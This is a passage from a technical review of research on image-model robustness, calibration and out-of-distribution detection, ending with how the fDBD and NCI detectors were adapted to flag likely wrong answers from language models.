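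The examples in the paper are mostly very hard to recognise, though the team did not test this on human viewers. A transformer that correctly classified 84.1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs still classified 57.8% correctly after the team cut them into 32-pixel patches and shuffled the patches. Its accuracy was 32.9% with 24-pixel patches, which do not line up with the transformer's 16-pixel grid. A comparable convolutional network, the older standard design for images, had an accuracy of 9.2%.

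To test whether the features that survive shuffling are reliable, Qin and colleagues trained a transformer on shuffled images alone. It reached 79.1% accuracy on ordinary photographs, five points below normal training. On the paintings and sketches of ImageNet-R, it scored 17 points below normal training, a loss of nearly half the accuracy. The features that survive shuffling, such as local texture, sufficed for in-distribution images but failed under distribution shift.

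The team therefore added scrambled copies to training as negative examples. In the simplest version, the target for a scrambled dog is an equal probability for every class. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, becomes

total loss = loss on ordinary images + λ × loss on scrambled images

where λ sets the weight of the scrambled copies. Other versions push the model's predictions or internal representations for the scrambled image away from those for the original.

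Training with rotated patches and equal-probability targets improved accuracy modestly, from 77.6% to 78.2% on ordinary ImageNet, from 50.8% to 52.4% on corrupted images and from 20.3% to 21.4% on ImageNet-R. Accuracy also rose by around one point when the baseline already used AugMix or had about ten times as much pretraining data. The team did not test calibration or robustness to deliberate attacks.

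The method processes twice as many images as the baseline. To check whether this explained the improvement, the team doubled the baseline's batch size (the number of images per training step), and its accuracy fell. But they kept the number of passes through the data the same, so the baseline still processed half as many images in total. Some of the gain could come from the extra computation.

### Fine-tuning without losing robustness

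At UCSB, Andong Hua led *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2023), which appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2024. It is about deliberate attacks on models that developers pretrain on one dataset and fine-tune on another. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer searches at each step for small changes to the images that maximize the model's errors, then trains on the changed images.

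Hua and colleagues compared six fine-tuning methods, all with adversarial training. When the model's pretraining had been standard rather than adversarial, the five methods that update few weights never reached 20% accuracy under attack on Caltech256, a set of object photographs. CLIP's much larger pretraining dataset did not help. Full fine-tuning depended less on the starting model. On CIFAR-10, one transformer reached 50.5% accuracy under attack after standard pretraining and 51.6% after adversarial pretraining.

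Linear probing, which trains only the final classification layer and takes the least compute, did best on Caltech256 and on a set of dog breeds when the starting model was robust. It leaves the robust features unchanged, while the other methods can distort them. It did badly on CIFAR-10, where the pretrained features suited the images less well.

The team proposes robust linear initialization, which combines the two approaches. The developer first trains only the final layer on attacked images, then uses the result as the starting point for another method. The table shows average accuracy across five datasets when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels.

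| Method | What it trains besides the final layer | Random start | Robust start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | 40.04% | 46.25% |
| Adapter | Small added modules | 42.43% | 43.34% |
| LoRA | Compact additions to some weights | 42.17% | 44.37% |
| Bias | The constants added in each layer | 43.74% | 44.20% |
| Visual prompt tuning | Extra inputs to each layer | 43.12% | not tested |
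| Linear probing | Nothing | 37.45% | not applicable |

Across the four methods with both results, the robust start added 2.44 points under attack and 3.88 on ordinary images. Two thirds of the large gain for full fine-tuning comes from the dog breeds, where the robust start raised accuracy under attack from 24.79% to 45.57%. But linear probing alone had already reached 45.45% there, so the second stage added almost nothing. The comparison with two earlier methods, TWINS and AutoLoRa, is uneven because their results came from an older network, and even ordinary full fine-tuning of the newer network beat them.

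Two rounds of adversarial training make the method slow. Using ordinary linear probing for the first round was faster but lowered full fine-tuning's accuracy under attack by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 on Caltech256. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) found a better way to save time. On the dog-breed dataset, a faster single-step attack worked about as well in the first round as the usual multi-step attack. The multi-step attack was still slightly better in the second round.

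### Prompts for shifted images

In *Towards Robust Prompts on Vision-Language Models* (Gu, Beirami and colleagues, 2023), a team led by Jindong Gu at Oxford adapted a model to shifted images without changing its weights. With five labelled images per class, a developer can show the model the examples most similar to each new picture, or use all of them to train a prompt made of numbers instead of words. The trained prompt did better than the similar examples on shifted images from classes it had covered, but worse on new classes. Gu and colleagues then combined the prompt with three copies of the picture at different sizes. On 32 classes from ImageNet-R, accuracy was 42.6% with similar examples, 58.9% with an ordinary trained prompt and 65.3% with the three sizes. They report gains on new classes too, but the model has to process every picture three times. People also can't read trained prompts,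 as Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Modeling Variants of Prompts for Vision-Language Models*. They instead trained CLIP-style models to handle many variants of a written prompt.

### Does protection carry over?

*Improving Robustness via Tilted Exponential Layer* (Puranik, Beirami and colleagues, 2023) gives the most direct evidence on whether protection against one failure helps with another. Bhagyashree Puranik led the work at UCSB. The method changes a network's first layer so that each unit acts as a template to compare with the image, much as radio receivers compare a noisy signal with a set of templates. Training rewards strong matches between some of the templates and the image. The layer converts the match scores into shares that add up to one, so strong matches suppress weak ones and small disturbances have less effect. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy on corrupted images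 rose from 72.3% to 80.4%, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.3% to 88.3%. Each training pass took about 39% longer, while prediction time barely changed. AugMix on its own did better on both kinds of image but gave far less protection against attacks.

Puranik and colleagues also combined the layer with adversarial training. The table shows accuracy in each case, with noise and fog at their highest severity. The attack used in training can change every pixel slightly, while the other is limited in total change, so it can change a few pixels a lot.

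| Training | Ordinary images | Noise | Fog | Attack used in adversarial training | Other attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.3% | 24.3% | 63.8% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| New layer | 88.3% | 75.3% | 51.8% | 41.5% | 46.5% |
| Adversarial training | 88.0% | 79.8% | 33.2% | 72.8% | 51.3% |
| Both | 86.4% | 81.6% | 39.0% | 66.8% | 64.5% |

Adversarial training helped greatly with noise but nearly halved accuracy in fog. Adding the new layer improved protection against the other attack but reduced protection against the attack used in training. An average over many corruptions would hide these differences. A developer building a camera for foggy roads would do better with standard training than with any alternative in the table.

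Robustness to attack doesn't guarantee good calibration either. In the AutoLabel experiments on CIFAR-10, mild adversarial training raised accuracy on corrupted images from 76.0% to 83.9% and cut ECE from 15.8 to 10.5. But on ordinary images, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 93.6% and ECE rose from 2.6 to 3.7. Adding AutoLabel reduced ECE to 2.0 on ordinary images and 6.5 on corrupted ones, but accuracy on ordinary images was still a point lower than with standard training.

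With much stronger attacks in training, ordinary accuracy was 61.6% with fixed labels and 85.2% with AutoLabel. Most of that difference came from varying the strength of the attacks during training, which AutoLabel also does. Doing this with fixed labels gave 81.4%.

Better calibration sometimes comes with better OOD detection. In the 2020 paper, Qin and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested whether the classifiers' uncertainty could distinguish CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images. They report AUROC, the chance that a random CIFAR-100 image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random CIFAR-10 image. Random guessing would score 0.5. AR-AdaLS scored 0.885 and label smoothing 0.832. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, scored 0.821, even though its ECE on ordinary CIFAR-10 images was lower than label smoothing's (0.78 against 1.07).

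## Can a model signal when it is likely to be wrong?

Someone who uses a finished model usually can't retrain it to be better calibrated. Litian Liu, first at MIT and later at Qualcomm, has worked with Qin on detectors that run on such a model without changing it. They built two for image classifiers and then adapted both to language models.

In the image papers, OOD images come from classes that the classifier never trained on, like the truck shown to a cat-and-dog classifier. The simplest warning sign is low softmax confidence, which is the probability the model assigns to its answer, but this probability is high for many OOD images.

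### Distance to a decision boundary

*Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (Liu and Qin, 2024) introduced a detector called fDBD. It uses the penultimate-layer feature z, the list of numbers that represents an input just before the network's final classification layer. For each class, the final layer has a list of weights w and a constant b, called the bias, and computes the score w · z + b. The network picks the class with the highest score.

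A decision boundary is where two classes tie for the highest score. Liu and Qin expected OOD features to lie closer to these boundaries than ID features. The 2020 calibration paper also measured closeness to a boundary, but it searched for small changes to the image itself, which is slow. Searching for the exact distance from a feature to the boundaries is also slow, taking 992 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.53 milliseconds for the classifier.

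fDBD uses a formula instead. If p is the predicted class and c is another class, the estimated distance to c is

D(z, c) = |(w_p − w_c) · z + (b_p − b_c)| / ‖w_p − w_c‖

The top of the fraction is the gap between two class scores that the classifier has already computed. The bottom is the length of the difference between the two lists of weights, which is the same for every image with that pair of classes. fDBD averages these distances over all the other classes and divides by the feature's distance from μ, the mean feature of the training images:

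fDBD score = average of D(z, c) / ‖z − μ‖

Suppose a classifier has three classes with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), no biases, and a mean training feature of (0, 0). An image with the feature (3, 1) gets class scores of 3, 1 and −3, so the classifier picks the first class. The estimated distances are 2/√2 = 1.41 to the second class and 6/2 = 3 to the third. Dividing their average, 2.21, by the feature's distance from the mean, 3.16, gives an fDBD score of 0.70. The classifier also picks the first class for an image with the feature (2.4, 2.2), but narrowly. This image's distances are 0.14 and 2.4 and its fDBD score is 0.39, so fDBD is more likely to flag it as OOD.

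The formula can underestimate a distance because it compares only two classes at a time. Moving the feature (3, 1) three units to the left, to (0, 1), makes the first and third classes tie, but the second class now scores higher than both. The nearest point where the third class ties for the highest score is (0, 0), which is 3.16 units away, not 3. Liu and Qin proved that the estimate is never too large and is exact for the nearest boundary. In their tests, the relative error was below 1.5%.

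The score divides by the distance from the mean because features far from the mean also tend to be far from the boundaries, whether or not the image is OOD. Without the division, an OOD image far from the mean could score as high as an ID image close to the mean. Doubling the feature (3, 1) to (6, 2) doubles both distances, so the score stays at 0.70.

### How well fDBD works

Like the 2020 paper, these papers measure detection with AUROC, but they give it as a percentage, so 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect separation of ID from OOD images. They also report the false positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95), which is the share of OOD images the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so lower is better.

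The table shows averages over four sets of OOD images and the time per image. The nearest-neighbour detector stores the features of the training images and flags a new image if its feature is far from them.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | Time | ImageNet AUROC | ImageNet FPR95 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 90.14 | 60.78 | 0.53 ms | 81.99 | 66.95 | 7.04 ms |
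| Nearest neighbours | 94.15 | 33.66 | 1.95 ms | 85.01 | 53.97 | 10.31 ms |
| fDBD | 94.20 | 31.09 | 0.53 ms | 89.26 | 51.19 | 6.81 ms |

On CIFAR-10, fDBD and nearest neighbours are almost equally accurate, but fDBD is faster. With a different network, DenseNet, nearest neighbours scored slightly higher, at 96.55 against 96.19. fDBD had a clear lead on ImageNet, where dividing by the distance from the mean raised its AUROC from 86.5 to 89.3. But at the 95% threshold, it still accepted about half of the OOD images, which is too many if nothing else checks the model's answers.

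fDBD's lead also depends on what other methods a developer uses. Scale, which rescales a network's features before detection, raised fDBD's AUROC on ImageNet to 95.61, but it raised the AUROC of Energy, an older detector that combines all the class scores, from 86.17 to 95.70. With Scale, measuring distances to the boundaries brought no benefit over Energy on this test.

Detection can conflict with generalization on images such as a slightly blurred photo of a dog, which a detector should ideally accept if the classifier still recognises the dog. When Liu and Qin replaced the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images with mildly corrupted ones, AUROC fell from 94.20 to 91.91, and then to 90.86 at the next level of corruption. *DisCoPatch* (2025) instead tested whether detectors flag corrupted images as OOD. fDBD's AUROC for images with random noise rose from 71.4 at the lowest severity to 99.0 at the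 highest. Users would arguably want detection to improve with severity, since classifiers also make more mistakes on badly corrupted images.

### Neural collapse and NCI

The other image detector draws on neural collapse, a pattern that Vardan Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. It appears when training continues after a classifier gets every training image right. The features of images in a class converge on one point, the class mean. The class means end up equally far from the overall mean, separated by equal angles that are as wide as possible. With three classes the angle is 120 degrees, and with ten it is about 96. Each class's weights also come to point in the same direction as its mean.

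After collapse, a training image's feature, measured from the overall mean, therefore points the same way as the weights of its class. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, expected new ID images to follow this pattern more closely than OOD images, which training never pushed towards any class. Their paper appeared at CVPR in 2025. The detector, NCI (for "neural collapse inspired"), uses the score

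NCI score = cos(w_p, z − μ) × ‖w_p‖ + α × ‖z‖₁

The cosine is 1 when the feature and the weights of the predicted class point in the same direction, and it decreases as the angle between them grows. Multiplying by the length of the weights adjusts for differences between classes. The last term is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in the feature, weighted by α. It is included because OOD features tend to lie closer to zero, and the cosine does not depend on the feature's distance from zero. Without that term, the two features in the earlier example score 0.95 and 0.74, so NCI ranks them in the same order as fDBD does.

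NCI works even when collapse is incomplete. On a CIFAR-10 classifier after 50 passes through the training data, its AUROC for detecting pictures of house numbers was 94.44, compared with 91.27 for softmax confidence.

Liu and Qin tested NCI on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark that includes OOD images quite similar to the ID ones. The table shows AUROC, and "Scale" is the Energy detector with rescaled features.

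| Detector | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 89.83 | 81.55 | 85.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 92.18 | 82.55 | 87.4 |
| Scale | 86.01 | 90.28 | 88.1 |
| fDBD | 89.36 | 86.05 | 87.7 |
| NCI | 90.46 | 88.56 | 89.5 |

NCI had the best average without ranking first on either test. It also ran about as fast as softmax confidence. The last term of the score made no difference on CIFAR-10 but raised AUROC on ImageNet from 84.41 to 88.56. NCI's lead was larger on Swin v2, a vision transformer, where it scored 80.97 and Scale scored 76.71. On ViT, another transformer, Scale was slightly ahead.

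The table may understate fDBD, which scores below softmax confidence on CIFAR-10. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 92.3 for fDBD on the same benchmark, three points higher than in the table, although the two papers give identical figures for softmax confidence and nearest neighbours. With the higher figure, fDBD beats NCI on CIFAR-10 and comes within half a point of it on average. These two tests are therefore weak evidence that NCI improves on fDBD.

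Ding and colleagues also used the boundary distance in training, dividing the class scores by the average distance before computing the loss. This raised fDBD's AUROC on the less similar OOD images from 93.19 to 96.92. It also improved calibration, as long as the developer still divided the scores by the distance when using the model.

In Liu and Qin's DenseNet tests, fDBD and two other detectors did much worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. AUROC fell from 94.27 to 82.63 for fDBD, by 13 points for nearest neighbours and by 17 for softmax confidence. The problem therefore isn't specific to fDBD, although *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025), which proposes a competing detector, cites fDBD's drop as evidence that it depends on well-separated classes. According to *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), the best detector for models that combine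 vision and language changes with the kind of image and the underlying model. Developers would need to compare detectors on their own model and data before choosing one.

### Treating each word as a classification

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its last layer has a list of weights for each token in its vocabulary and computes a score for each one, much as an image classifier does for each class. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, ICML 2026), which Qin co-authored, therefore treats each new token as a classification. It compares a hallucination to an image classifier's answer for a class it was not trained on, since in both cases the model has to produce an output.

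Both detectors need the mean training feature, but developers often keep their training data private, and computing the mean over all of it would be very expensive. Liu and colleagues replace it with the point where the scores of all the tokens are as nearly equal as possible. They reason that the mean should lie near the point where the model is most uncertain. If W contains the weights of all the tokens and b their biases, the point is

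z* = −(WᵀPW)†WᵀPb

where P subtracts the average over the vocabulary and † marks a generalised form of matrix inverse. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models they tested, has no biases, so z* is just zero. They tried this on CSQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common sense. With zero as the mean, NCI's AUROC was 66.07. With a mean estimated from CSQA's training questions, it was 62.79.

Applied directly, fDBD would average the distances to the whole vocabulary, including rare symbols that the model would never write at that point. Liu and colleagues instead average over the k highest-scoring alternatives to the model's top choice:

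token score = (1/k) × Σ D(z, c) / ‖z − z*‖

This helps a little. On CSQA, AUROC was 68.15 with all tokens, 69.24 with the top 1,000 and 68.64 with only one.

The answer's score is the average of its tokens' scores, including those for any reasoning before the final answer, and a low average signals a likely error. Language models often choose tokens partly at random, so they may not write the highest-scoring token, but results on CSQA were about the same with random sampling. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model soon becomes uncertain after an unlikely token, which lowers the scores of later tokens.

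### Results on wrong answers

The table shows AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and AQuA contains multiple-choice algebra questions. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. The "best baseline" column gives the highest result among ten existing methods, including perplexity, and which method scores highest varies by row.

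| Model | Test | Perplexity | Best baseline | NCI | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | CSQA | 63.23 | 66.01 | 66.07 | 69.24 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 69.63 | 74.29 | 76.32 | 76.36 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AQuA | 72.85 | 72.85 | 74.41 | 76.20 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | CSQA | 61.94 | 68.01 | 71.60 | 72.47 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | GSM8K | 71.54 | 76.22 | 75.83 | 77.19 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | AQuA | 71.66 | 74.17 | 78.19 | 78.22 |

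fDBD beat the best baseline in every row, by 1.0 to 4.5 points. This is a demanding comparison, because a user would have to choose one baseline in advance. The AQuA results are less certain than the others, since that test has only 254 questions. An AUROC of 76 is also far from reliable. It means that about a quarter of the time, a random wrong answer gets a safer score than a random right one.

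The detectors add little computing time. Generating a token with Llama-3.2-3B took 31.94 milliseconds without a detector and 32.71 with fDBD. Methods such as SelfCheckGPT require the model to answer the same question several times, then check the answers for contradictions. This comparison is harder for reasoning tasks because correct answers can follow different steps. On AQuA, SelfCheckGPT's AUROC was about 66 whether it used three samples or ten.

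On the larger Qwen-3-32B, fDBD beat perplexity and two other simple baselines on all three tests, with an AUROC ranging from 65.37 on AQuA to 80.60 on GSM8K. NCI did slightly worse than perplexity on GSM8K. None of the models tested is a current frontier model. Running the detectors also requires access to a model's internal features, which companies that offer a model only as an online service usually don't provide.

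Liu and colleagues count any incorrect answer as a hallucination, so their tests don't distinguish arithmetic slips from invented facts. This definition suits a user who only wants to know which answers to check, but it makes the results weaker evidence that the detectors can recognise invented facts in particular. It also weakens the comparison with OOD detection, because a model can get a familiar kind of question wrong or repeat a misconception that was common in its training data.

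Liu and colleagues tested NCI and fDBD on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common misconceptions. NCI scored 68.17 and fDBD 67.83, compared with 63.78 for perplexity. They acknowledge that the methods' advantage can shrink on TriviaQA, where both right and wrong answers are often only a few tokens long. One possible reason is that the average is then based on very few measurements.

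### Criticisms of geometric detectors

Two other studies raise doubts about how much geometry can show about errors, though neither tested fDBD or NCI. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) examined three measures based on a model's internal features or its attention (how strongly each token draws on others). They gave Llama-3.1-8B right and wrong answers to questions about multiplication, history and counting. For the largest errors, the attention measure had AUROCs of 86, 75 and 65 on these subjects respectively, but only 60 when the researchers pooled the questions. Typical scores differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers, so no single threshold worked for all three.

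This problem could also affect fDBD and NCI. Liu and colleagues report AUROC and choose k separately for each test, so their results don't show whether one threshold would work for a general chatbot. Yeats and colleagues largely solved the problem for their own measures by comparing each answer with six altered versions, such as the original number plus one. Pooled AUROC for small errors rose to between 89 and 96. Such versions are easy to make when the answer is a number but would be harder to make for a paragraph of medical advice.

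In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) argues that some factual errors can't be detected from sentence embeddings, the lists of numbers that a separate program uses to represent a text's meaning. The program learns which texts are related, but not whether they are true, and "Sydney" and "Canberra" are similar answers to a question about Australia's capital. On 817 pairs of true and false answers from TruthfulQA, Marín's main geometric measure had an AUROC of 53.5, close to chance. A trained classifier reached 73.1, but Marín attributes this to writing style, because the true answers were longer and more cautious.

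Marín's argument applies to detectors that use only the text. fDBD and NCI use the features of the model that wrote the answer, which may show that "Canberra" was nearly as likely as "Sydney" when the model wrote "Sydney". Their AUROC of about 68 on TruthfulQA suggests that such information exists, although the two experiments aren't directly comparable because Liu and colleagues scored answers that the model wrote itself, while Marín used the dataset's true and false answers. If a model has firmly learned that the capital is Sydney, its feature may be far from every boundary, and neither detector would be likely to flag the answer.
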